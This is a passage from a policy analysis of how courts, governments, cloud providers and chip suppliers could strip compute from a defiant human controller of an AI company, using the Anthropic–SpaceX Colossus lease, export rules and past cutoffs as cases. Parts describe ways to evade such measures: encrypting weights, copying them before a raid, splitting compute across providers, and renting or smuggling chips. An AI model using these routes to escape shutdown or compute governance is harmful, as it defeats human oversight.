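Some planned data centres will not use the grid. Amazon is developing one in West Texas with 7.6 gigawatts of gas-fired power (Pomerantz, *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, 2026). That is twice the demand that left PJM's grid in July 2026. Thirty miles away, Microsoft and Chevron are developing another of about 2 gigawatts. In Utah, Caterpillar is installing 4 gigawatts of gas generators for a single campus, which is more than Austin's total power demand (*Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?*, New Labor Forum, 2026).

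Whether a government can cut the power depends partly on who owns the plant. New Labor Forum also describes three gas-fired plants under construction in Louisiana for one Meta data centre, but the utility Entergy is building those. Meta will therefore still depend on an outside company that answers to state regulators. An off-grid site may have no utility that a court could order to cut the power. The grid operator could not cut off a developer that rented machines from Amazon in West Texas, but Amazon could still withdraw the machines.

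The hardest case is a developer that owns both the data centre and the generators. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came close to this in Memphis, where it ran gas turbines beside its data centre for months in 2024 and 2025 before it got an air-pollution permit. The county health department then granted a permit for 15 turbines and let the site keep operating. If local officials were that reluctant to close a large employer over pollution, they might be at least as reluctant to do so over a dispute about who runs the company.

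Even so, a gas plant needs fuel, and a remote campus may depend on one or two pipelines for it. The pipeline company can close a valve if a court orders it to, so the owner has swapped one supplier for another that the government may find just as easily. A nuclear reactor would offer better protection against a fuel cutoff, since it can run for a year or more between refuellings. New Labor Forum also describes a planned Texas complex whose developers want four reactors and three gas plants. But a reactor needs a federal licence, and the federal regulator can order it to shut down.

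The controller might not need a campus like this to keep an existing model running. Downing (2026), in *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 terawatts of electricity*, reports a Harvard-led estimate that 403 very large American data centres used about 82 terawatt-hours in a year. That is an average of about 23 megawatts each, a tiny fraction of the supply planned in West Texas, but a site of that size could run many copies of a model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that there is "no single plug to pull", because powerful AI systems already run across many machines. If a controller had contracts at five ordinary data centres, the authorities would have to go through the whole procedure five times.

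### Can the president seize a data centre?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued. Less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against the government by six votes to three. It held that even in wartime the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution to take private property, and that Truman had authority from neither.

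Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to such cases. Under it, a president's power is strongest when Congress has approved the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. Truman's power was at its weakest because Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided not to. A president who sent troops or marshals into a data centre today would need a statute that authorised it.

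The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The Act still lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other work, and lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. A president might use these powers to make a cloud provider reassign machines from the controller to a defence project, which would reduce the controller's compute without anyone entering the building. But the government would have to show a real defence need, and the board's appointee would not gain control of the controller's model under the Act.

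Some other seizure powers remain in force. Under the law on military conscription, the president can take over a plant whose owner refuses to give priority to certain orders for the armed forces. This power covers "articles or materials", which may not include access to an AI model, and a controller could avoid seizure by continuing to supply the Pentagon. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take control of facilities for wire communication during a war or threat of war, but it is unclear whether a data centre is such a facility. A lawful seizure would also be expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to pay fair value for property it takes, and a large AI campus costs billions of dollars.

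Courts have better tools than the president for this problem. During a lawsuit, a court can appoint a receiver, a neutral person who takes charge of a company's property and can run its business. If the losing side refuses to hand something over, a federal court can appoint someone else to do it and can send marshals to take possession. A court needs good grounds for such drastic steps, but a controller's refusal to obey a judgment would probably be enough. A receiver would also try to keep the company working under different management, which is what the board wants. If the president ordered a seizure, the government would hold the data centre and the board would have to get it back.

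### What the occupiers would find

After seizing the steel mills, Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States, since they knew how to make steel. The government wanted production to continue and did not object to the managers staying. An official who seized a data centre to remove a defiant controller could hardly ask her to keep running it.

A government that seizes a data centre might not be able to use the model without help from someone who ran it. A developer can encrypt the weights and keep the key elsewhere. The machines need the key when they start up, so if the site loses power during a raid, the weights on its disks may be unusable afterwards. Some newer AI chips can also keep data encrypted in memory while they work, which protects it even from someone with physical access to the machine. San Francisco had a similar problem in 2008, when Terry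 Childs, an engineer who ran the city's network, refused to hand over the passwords.

A judge can order the controller to produce the key and jail her for contempt until she does. This often works, but some people will stay in jail for years rather than comply. H. Beatty Chadwick, a Pennsylvania lawyer, spent 14 years in jail because a divorce court believed he had hidden about $2.5 million abroad and could bring it back. He never produced the money. The engineers are probably a better hope, because some of them may also have access to the key and be less willing to go to jail to protect the controller's position.

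If the controller has already copied the weights to another site, the raid secures only the building and its chips. Losing those may still persuade her to negotiate, but the board would do better to surprise her before she copies the weights. A court can issue a temporary emergency order without notifying the other side first, and a board that expects resistance would be wise to request one covering every known site before it announces the dismissal.

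### Data centres in other countries

Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in their sample of large AI clusters and China about 15%, with the rest spread thinly across other countries. The sample covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, and much has been built since, notably in the Gulf. In 2025 the Emirati company G42 agreed to build Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

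A state that hosts a foreign company's data centre can do most of what American officials can, and sometimes more. If the state owns the electricity company, it may be able to order a disconnection without the legal difficulties that Colgan and colleagues found in the United States. It can cancel permits, withhold visas from engineers, or arrest the local manager. But it can only act against what is on its territory. If OpenAI's leadership turned defiant, Abu Dhabi could take one cluster offline, but the company's American sites would keep running.

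An American board that wanted help from a foreign government would usually start in court. In many legal systems, the law of the place where a company is incorporated determines who may act for it, so a Delaware judgment should carry weight. The foreign court would still have to recognise the judgment and apply it to a local subsidiary, which has its own directors. Allen Wu kept control of Arm China partly because Arm could not simply have a British board's decision enforced in Shenzhen. A host state might also prefer the controller to the board, particularly if the controller promises to keep jobs and computers in the country.

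If a host state takes a data centre, the foreign owner may be able to claim compensation under an investment treaty. There are thousands of these treaties, and most let a foreign investor take the state to an international tribunal. In 2014, for example, arbitrators ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the Russian state had broken up. Russia has refused to pay, and the shareholders have spent years pursuing its assets abroad. Some investors lack this protection. The United States has no investment treaty with the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, though American companies can sometimes qualify by investing through a subsidiary in a country that has one.

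A host state that only enforces a court judgment is in a much safer position. Treaties generally do not count ordinary law enforcement as a seizure of property. The company would also have little reason to complain, because the board's appointee would speak for it and would have asked for the state's help. Claims are more likely to come from outsiders who lose money, such as the building's owner or other tenants whose machines shut down.

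The host state also has to consider how the company's home government will react. China answered the Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia with export restrictions within days. A Gulf state that seized an American company's servers would risk losing the American chips that its own AI plans depend on. That risk would largely disappear if Washington supported the board, and would be much greater if it supported the controller. A foreign host would therefore probably ask the American government before acting.

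### Attacking a data centre

In the extreme case, a state could try to disable another state's AI project by sabotage or military force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect this threat to work as a deterrent. States would hold back from seeking dominance through AI because they would know that rivals would respond with cyberattacks or, if those failed, strikes on data centres. Critics have replied that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. A missile launch is unmistakable, but states have not agreed what an intolerable AI project looks like or how to tell when one is close to success. A project spread over many sites might also survive, and the country under attack might treat the attack as the start of a war.

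An attack is a very poor way to remove a particular controller. It would destroy the machines that a successor needs, and copies of the weights could survive elsewhere. People with no part in the dispute could die. An attack would also give the controller a strong argument for staying, because her staff and government would be much less likely to accept a change of leadership while a foreign power was bombing the company.

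## Can a cloud provider or landlord cut a developer off?

A company that rents out computers can stop a customer's work by closing the customer's account, without entering a building or touching the power supply. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent machines from a company whose chief executive publicly warned that he might want them back.

### The SpaceX lease

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Colossus 1 has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips on which most AI systems run. Musk had built it to train Grok, the assistant made by his AI company, xAI, which SpaceX had absorbed. It was available because SpaceX had trouble connecting it to its other data centres, according to Bloomberg, cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).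 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and some capacity at its newer neighbour, Colossus II.

Musk then wrote on X that his company could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's models did anything to "harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the press release contained no such condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Nobody appears to have confirmed since then that the contract includes one. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, that it did not have to publish the agreements. The exit terms that the two companies have disclosed concern only dates and notice.

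SpaceX hardly needs a clause about harming humanity, because it can end the agreements without giving a reason. Accounts differ on how soon it could do so. Under the terms in the prospectus that SpaceX published on 20 May, ahead of its share sale, Anthropic would pay until May 2029, but either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). About a week later, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease. He said that SpaceX had asked for the short term and would provide "a reasonable off-ramp", but might need the machines back if compute became very scarce. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treats this as a much smaller commitment than people had inferred from the prospectus.

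SpaceX's final prospectus, dated 12 June, mostly reconciles the two accounts. Neither side could give notice during the first three months, and after that either could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, which is probably what Musk meant. The payments would run to 2029 only if both companies wanted to continue.

So far both companies have wanted a larger deal. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared their filings and found that the deal had grown considerably by October. Anthropic now expects to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which should happen this December. Neither side can give notice under one of the two agreements until January 2027, or under the other until March, so the earliest possible exits are in early April and at the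 end of May.

Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, thinks SpaceX could then cancel and offer the same machines at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have to accept. Musk answered that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX will earn less if compute becomes cheap. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the exchange in *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). A few days later, after reports that Anthropic might leave in mid-2027, Musk said SpaceX would happily take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite.

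A landlord's right to end the contract on 90 days' notice would do little to help a board remove a defiant controller. She would know when the machines were going to stop, and would have three months to copy the weights and rent other machines. To act faster, the landlord would need a breach of contract or a court order.

### Anthropic's other suppliers

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on its suppliers because it was about to sell stock to the public. The table takes the SpaceX figures from Cape Fear Advisors and the rest from Anthropic's filing of 2 November, as summarised by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Each supplier's share is the amount committed to it divided by the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had committed in total, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure.

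| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | Share of total | Known ways out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | 14% | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 13% | Either side, on 90 days' notice from January or March 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | 12% | Anthropic may cancel if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
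| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | 5% | Anthropic may cancel if Microsoft breaches, or for capacity not yet delivered |

It is unclear whether the total includes the whole SpaceX contract. If the total excludes the contract entirely, all four shares are slightly lower. More than half of the money goes to others, such as firms that lease chips, data-centre developers and smaller cloud companies. A later filing raised the total to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

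The last column mostly shows when Anthropic may stop paying. The published summaries don't make clear when Amazon, Google or Microsoft may stop serving Anthropic. Cloud companies' standard terms usually let them suspend a customer immediately for a serious breach or a security risk, but a customer of this size negotiates its own contract.

On these figures, losing any one supplier would remove at most about a seventh of what Anthropic has contracted for. But the figures add up money over periods of very different lengths, so electrical capacity is a better guide to the number of machines. In an announcement on the website of GIC, a Singaporean state investor, Anthropic listed agreements for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and another 5 from Google and the chip company Broadcom. SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts running in total at the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力*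 (2026), a Chinese news report. Leaving out Microsoft and the smaller suppliers, even if Anthropic had been renting all of that, SpaceX would have supplied only about 15% of the combined capacity, and Amazon and Google about 43% each.

### What is running now

Most of those gigawatts do not exist yet. A cutoff can only take away machines that are running, and SpaceX matters much more for those. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX earned about $5.03 billion from one customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter. So about half of that spending went to SpaceX, which accounts for roughly an eighth of Anthropic's long-term commitments.

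SpaceX probably supplied well under half of the working machines, even though it received half of the spending, because its compute was probably more expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which it said costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year ones. Anthropic did not name the supplier there, but the amount is so close to SpaceX's earnings that most of it probably went to SpaceX.

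The risk may be greatest next spring. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) observe in *Anthropic, Amended* that SpaceX's capacity could end before its replacement arrives. Once fully delivered, the SpaceX machines will cost Anthropic about $37 billion a year, compared with the roughly $46 billion it expects to pay under its firm long-term commitments in the year to September 2027.

Anthropic has prepared for losing a supplier. It runs its models on four kinds of chip and has written software that distributes work among those chips and its cloud providers. This took "years of significant investment", according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). But the software can only move work to machines with spare capacity, and Anthropic says its customers already want more compute than it has.

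A developer that lost one supplier would probably cut research first. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on research and development, much of it on compute. A defiant controller could thus lose more than half of her machines, stop training new models, and still serve most of her customers. Losing a single supplier would put her under heavy pressure but would not stop the system.

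### Why a supplier might not want to

Anthropic's suppliers would also lose money if they cut it off. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from Anthropic and Google, and that Anthropic alone provided about a third of its revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX told the SEC that it could "easily" find other customers because machines were in short supply. That is plausible at the moment, but SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence, because it was arguing that it did not need to publish the contract.

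Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic. Google held about 14% in June, and estimates put Amazon's share in the mid-to-high teens, according to Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*. If either cut Anthropic off, its stake would lose value. But a shareholder that thought a defiant chief executive was ruining the company might be willing to help the board, as long as the interruption was short.

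All four suppliers also sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's, so they might be glad to see it in trouble. The controller would certainly accuse them of that. Musk's position is the most awkward, because he controls one developer and is the landlord of another.

### Renting the building instead

Anthropic wants to depend less on these competitors. It has started to lease chips directly and put them in dedicated buildings that other firms run for it, an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct. The first such building opened this year. This does not make Anthropic an owner in the usual sense. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $321.4 billion in leases that it had signed but that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

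Anthropic then has a building operator, a chip lessor and a power supplier instead of one cloud company. Any of them could stop the site, and the operator's staff could do it in minutes. But they would have less reason than a cloud company to get involved. A landlord that locks out a tenant who has paid the rent risks a lawsuit, and it normally has no reason to care who runs the tenant. A firm that leases chips can usually take them back if the payments stop, but a defiant controller with access to the company's bank accounts would keep paying. It would therefore help a board to get control of those accounts early.

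### Developers that own their data centres

Google designs its own AI chips (TPUs) and runs most of its AI in its own data centres, so no outside provider can cut it off. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google also rents some machines from SpaceX for $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. If SpaceX ended that contract, Google would have less spare capacity, but its models would keep running.

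Meta also builds its own data centres, but in October 2025 it put its giant Louisiana project into a joint venture that is 80% owned by funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl. Meta leases the site back and manages it, and its own staff run the computers. To evict Meta, Blue Owl would have to go to court like any other landlord.

SpaceX's xAI is the clearest case of a developer that a cloud provider or landlord couldn't cut off, because the same company owns the data centres, trains the model and rents out spare capacity. If SpaceX's board dismissed Musk and he refused to leave, the board would have to turn to the courts, electricity suppliers or chip makers.

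### Three customers who lost service

No cloud provider is known to have cut off a leading AI developer, but three cases from other fields give some idea of how quickly a provider can act and what the customer can do about it.

| Customer | Notice | Time offline | Where the customer went | Court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, social network (Amazon, January 2021) | About 30 hours | Five weeks | SkySilk, a small hosting company | Judge refused to make Amazon restore service |
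| Israeli military intelligence unit (Microsoft, September 2025) | Not published, but seven weeks after press reports | None known | Reportedly planned to use Amazon | None known |
| Chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (Microsoft, 2025, disputed) | Not published | Lost one email account; the court stayed online | Proton, a Swiss email service | None known |

On Saturday 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend its service at the end of Sunday. Amazon had complained for weeks about posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to fix the problem. Judge Barbara Rothstein held that Amazon could immediately suspend a customer in breach, and Parler had not denied that the posts broke the rules. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, told the court that several large hosting companies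 had refused to take it on.

Parler's board dismissed Matze, the chief executive, on 29 January, while the network was still offline. He said that the investor Rebekah Mercer controlled the board and that he had disagreed with her about how to run the site. Amazon had not asked for his dismissal, so this is weak evidence that a cutoff can force a controller out. It does show that a cutoff can coincide with a change of leadership, and perhaps that a chief executive has less bargaining power while the product is offline.

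The Israeli case shows that a customer with enough warning can move its data before being cut off. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, with *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft opened an inquiry, and on 25 September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had already moved the data, within days of the first article. Microsoft continued to serve other parts of the Israeli defence ministry. A defiant controller who saw a cutoff coming could move her model's weights in the same way, and much more easily, because even a very large model takes up far less space than an archive of phone calls.

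In February 2025 the United States put sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which made it risky for American companies to serve him. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email account. Microsoft disputes the story and says it never stopped serving the court, though it said it had been in touch with the court while Khan was being disconnected. It remains unclear who closed the account. Even this small cutoff persuaded the court to look for another supplier, and it has since decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

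Parler and the intelligence unit both found other providers, but that might be harder for an AI developer. Parler needed ordinary servers, which hundreds of companies rent out, whereas a developer needs thousands of AI chips, which are scarce. It might wait months for enough chips to train a new model, although it could probably find enough to run an existing one much sooner.

### Asking the provider for the keys

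None of these providers wanted to change who ran the customer. A board replacing its management would want that, and a cloud provider can help in a way that a utility can't. Once a court has confirmed the board's appointee, the appointee can ask the provider to reset the main administrator's password and lock out the old management. The appointee would then control the account and the weights stored in it, and the machines could keep running throughout.

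Providers have procedures for customers who have lost access to their accounts, for instance after an administrator leaves on bad terms. These procedures require proof of identity and authority, which the two sides would dispute, so a provider would probably want a court judgment before granting access. It might freeze the account in the meantime so that nobody could copy or delete anything.

Encryption can defeat this, as it can defeat a raid. Many customers keep their encryption keys in the provider's own key store, where the account's new administrator could use them, but a controller who expected trouble could keep them on her own equipment instead. A board could guard against this by requiring that someone outside the chief executive's control always hold a copy of the keys.

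### Cloud companies as enforcers

A few years ago, cloud providers seemed likely to be given a formal role in policing AI. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposed that they protect the models on their machines from theft, record who was using large amounts of compute, check what customers said about that use, and help enforce the rules. If a developer broke the rules, the government could tell the provider to limit or withdraw the developer's compute.

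The proposal was attractive because a few companies provide most of the compute for large training runs and already measure each customer's use in order to bill for it. But a developer could evade it by splitting its work among several providers so that none saw the whole, moving to a country without such rules, or building its own data centre. Providers also promise not to look at what their customers are doing, and would lose business if they broke that promise.

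Governments took up parts of the idea and then dropped most of them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a very capable model. The reporting duty rested on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before Commerce had made the rule final. California came closer to making computing providers enforcers. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to be able to promptly shut down a customer's work on the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the narrower law he signed a year later placed duties on developers but not on cloud providers.

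The AI Kill Switch Act now before Congress also puts its main duty on developers. SB 1047 would have been more useful to a board because it would have required providers to build and maintain the means to carry out a shutdown, and a judge could then have ordered them to use it. It would not have given a board the right to order a shutdown.

### How many providers it would take

A single provider can cut a developer off if the developer keeps everything with it. Many start-ups do, as do firms that adapt somebody else's model for a special purpose. INF Tech, the Shanghai company that trained its systems in an Indonesian data centre, may be another example. The controller of such a company could still start again elsewhere if she had a copy of the weights, but she couldn't run them until she found other computers.

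Anthropic's controller is in a much stronger position. Amazon, Google or SpaceX could each halt whatever Anthropic was training on its machines, and SpaceX could probably force Anthropic to ration its services. But all three would have to act, along with Microsoft and the operators of the dedicated buildings, to stop the existing models. OpenAI's controller is in a similar position. OpenAI depended mainly on Microsoft until early 2025, but by that November it had agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon, on top of a contract with Oracle reportedly worth $300 billion.

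The providers would also need to act at nearly the same time, or the controller would move her work from the first one that cut her off to another. But companies that compete with Anthropic can't safely agree among themselves to cut it off, because American antitrust law restricts boycotts by rivals. When Parler accused Amazon of conspiring with Twitter, Judge Rothstein rejected the claim at that stage because the evidence was "dwindlingly slight". There would be far stronger evidence against four competitors that had agreed on a time for the shutdown. It would be safer for a court to send each provider its own order with the same deadline, because they would then be obeying a judge and would not need to agree with each other.

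No provider or group of providers could stop Google, Meta or SpaceX, because these companies rent extra machines only when it suits them and could do without the rented ones. Each still buys at least some of its equipment from other companies, and even Google's own chips come from factories that Google does not own.

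## Can a chip supplier stop a controller by refusing to sell?

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Google's chips and nearly all the advanced AI chips that Google's American competitors use. Even a developer that owns its data centres needs new chips to keep expanding.

### From design to data centre

Several companies work on an AI chip before it reaches a data centre. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits, and TSMC prints them on silicon using lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the type of machine needed for the most advanced chips. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to the research group Epoch AI.

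The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data quickly enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all of this memory. In the last main step, advanced packaging, TSMC or another company joins the processor and memory into one unit. Packaging and memory, rather than processors, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The delays in this table are rough estimates.

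| Step | Main companies | Where | Whom they could single out | Delay before a controller runs short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and sale | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | United States | One customer | Until the next delivery |
| Manufacturing and packaging | TSMC | Mostly Taiwan, some in Arizona | One designer | Several months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | One designer | Several months |
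| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | One chip factory | Years |

The companies at the bottom of the table have few or no competitors, but they can't cut off one controller alone. If ASML stopped selling machines to TSMC, every AI developer would eventually suffer, and TSMC could keep making chips with its existing machines in the meantime. TSMC could stop making Google's chips, but it doesn't know which of Nvidia's chips will end up with a particular developer. Nvidia is in a better position to know, but it would also have to stop server makers and cloud companies from passing chips on to that developer.

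Refusing to sell would cost Nvidia less than a cutoff would cost a cloud provider, because demand for AI chips still exceeds supply (Epoch AI, *AI chips*) and Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else. Its lawyers might still object, because a dominant company under antitrust investigation would be wary of cutting off a customer on its own initiative. The US Justice Department has opened such an investigation into Nvidia, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

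A government order would better protect Nvidia if it refused to sell, but export law doesn't apply to sales inside the United States, and an order under the Defense Production Act would require a real defence need.

### What happens to a controller who gets no more chips

When a supplier refuses to deliver, the chips a controller already has keep running. She can serve as many customers as before and train models of the same size. But she can no longer grow, which matters because everyone else is growing very fast.

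Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock of AI compute grows at the same rate, a controller who has 10% of it and can get no more would have 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. Her share would halve about every nine months, whatever its starting size.

This calculation depends on several assumptions:

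- The total stock grows as fast as sales. This is roughly true at the moment, since Epoch AI also found that total computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year.
- Growth continues at this pace. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, so the rate has already fallen a lot. If the stock grew only 1.5 times a year, she would keep 67% of her share after one year and 44% after two.
- The freeze is complete, with no rented, second-hand or smuggled chips.
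- None of her chips fail.

The last assumption makes little difference. In 2024 Meta reported that faulty chips or chip memory had interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 220 times in 54 days, on about 16,000 Nvidia chips. That is about nine faults a year for every hundred chips. If each fault destroyed a chip, the controller would keep 36% of her share after one year and 13% after two, instead of 40% and 16%. The real losses would probably be smaller, because some chips work again after a restart or repair.

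She would also need spare parts for the cooling, network and power equipment, though she could strip some servers for parts to keep others running. Her copy of Nvidia's software would keep working without updates, but security flaws would go unfixed, and newer AI software might eventually stop supporting her chips. These problems would probably take years to halt a well-staffed data centre.

The controller would fall behind a leading rival faster. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, but if a rival's compute tripled each year, a controller who started level and got no new chips would have a ninth as much after two years.

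### The export rule of November 2026

The US government has tried for several years to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, and the gaps in that effort are the best evidence of how a refusal to sell works in practice. Since November 2023, a company with headquarters in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo has needed an American licence to buy such chips, even through a subsidiary elsewhere. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed this on 31 May 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). But a Chinese company could still rent the chips, as INF Tech did in Indonesia.

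On 16 November 2026 BIS filed an interim final rule meant to close the gap. It took effect three days later, without the usual period for public comment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes the main changes. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or an embargoed country. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one, because Commerce thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on, but qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to accept orders from designers that BIS has not approved. Johnson says companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get the new licences.

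The rule gives Commerce only indirect influence over chips already installed. Controls of this kind normally apply when somebody exports or transfers a chip, so a data centre that keeps a Chinese customer mainly risks losing its next delivery. An operator that wants to expand will take that risk seriously, but one that is content with the chips it has may not.

American law has one way to restrict the use of chips after a sale. If they were exported illegally, anyone who knowingly uses or services them may also be breaking the law. BIS chose not to enforce this strictly in May, when it told "bona fide" data centre operators that its guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice", as quoted by Holland & Knight (2026). Even strict enforcement would not let US officials physically shut down servers in other countries.

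The rule sorts customers by where their headquarters are, so it would also be of little use to a board trying to remove an American chief executive. A licence condition might be more useful. Tang and Tran (2026) report in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that members of an expert working group thought it "quite doable" to attach conditions to chip exports, such as approved locations and screened users. Commerce could in principle require an overseas operator to cut off any customer whose management a court had found illegitimate, though no such condition appears to exist.

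### How chips get through anyway

Renting is the easiest way around a refusal to sell. The leading AI developers together probably have less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so there are many other owners to rent from. Tang and Tran cite reports of Chinese customers using intermediaries to conceal that they were renting from cloud companies. If a customer can split a job among ten rentals, regulators have to watch for rentals a tenth of the size, and their checks start to cover ordinary researchers and start-ups.

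Smuggling is harder to measure. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Anthropic rents, has more chips than that middle estimate. But Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a single company, Megaspeed, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. Smuggling on that scale could supply a leading developer.

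Governments also change their minds. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* allowed case-by-case approval of exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful older chip. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that Chinese buyers could get almost a million of them under the new policy. Ten months later, the Commerce Department was tightening its rules again. A refusal to sell takes a year or two to have much effect, so it can easily fail because the government loses interest first.

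Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, argue that three years of chip restrictions did not give the United States a lasting lead, and that Chinese models are now at or near the frontier. This is decent evidence that a refusal to sell that still lets some chips through will not stop a determined developer with state backing. It is weaker evidence about a complete freeze, which China never faced. About 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI, which also puts the capacity of a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2. An American company in a dispute with its own board could not count on help from a national chip industry.

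### Will developers need fewer chips?

Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips, which might make a refusal to sell pointless. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published internal data on how the company's models had improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

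Doing 10²⁶ operations doesn't take very many chips. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second and might achieve 40% of that in practice. About 32,000 of them, roughly a seventh as many chips as Colossus 1 has, could therefore do 10²⁶ operations in three months. INF Tech's 2,300 newer chips would need about a year and a half to do the same.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the news "really bad" for most proposals to govern AI by monitoring large clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim covered only "most" models, so the strongest ones could have used more computation. He guessed that matching one of those models might take about 10²⁶ operations even with this year's better methods.

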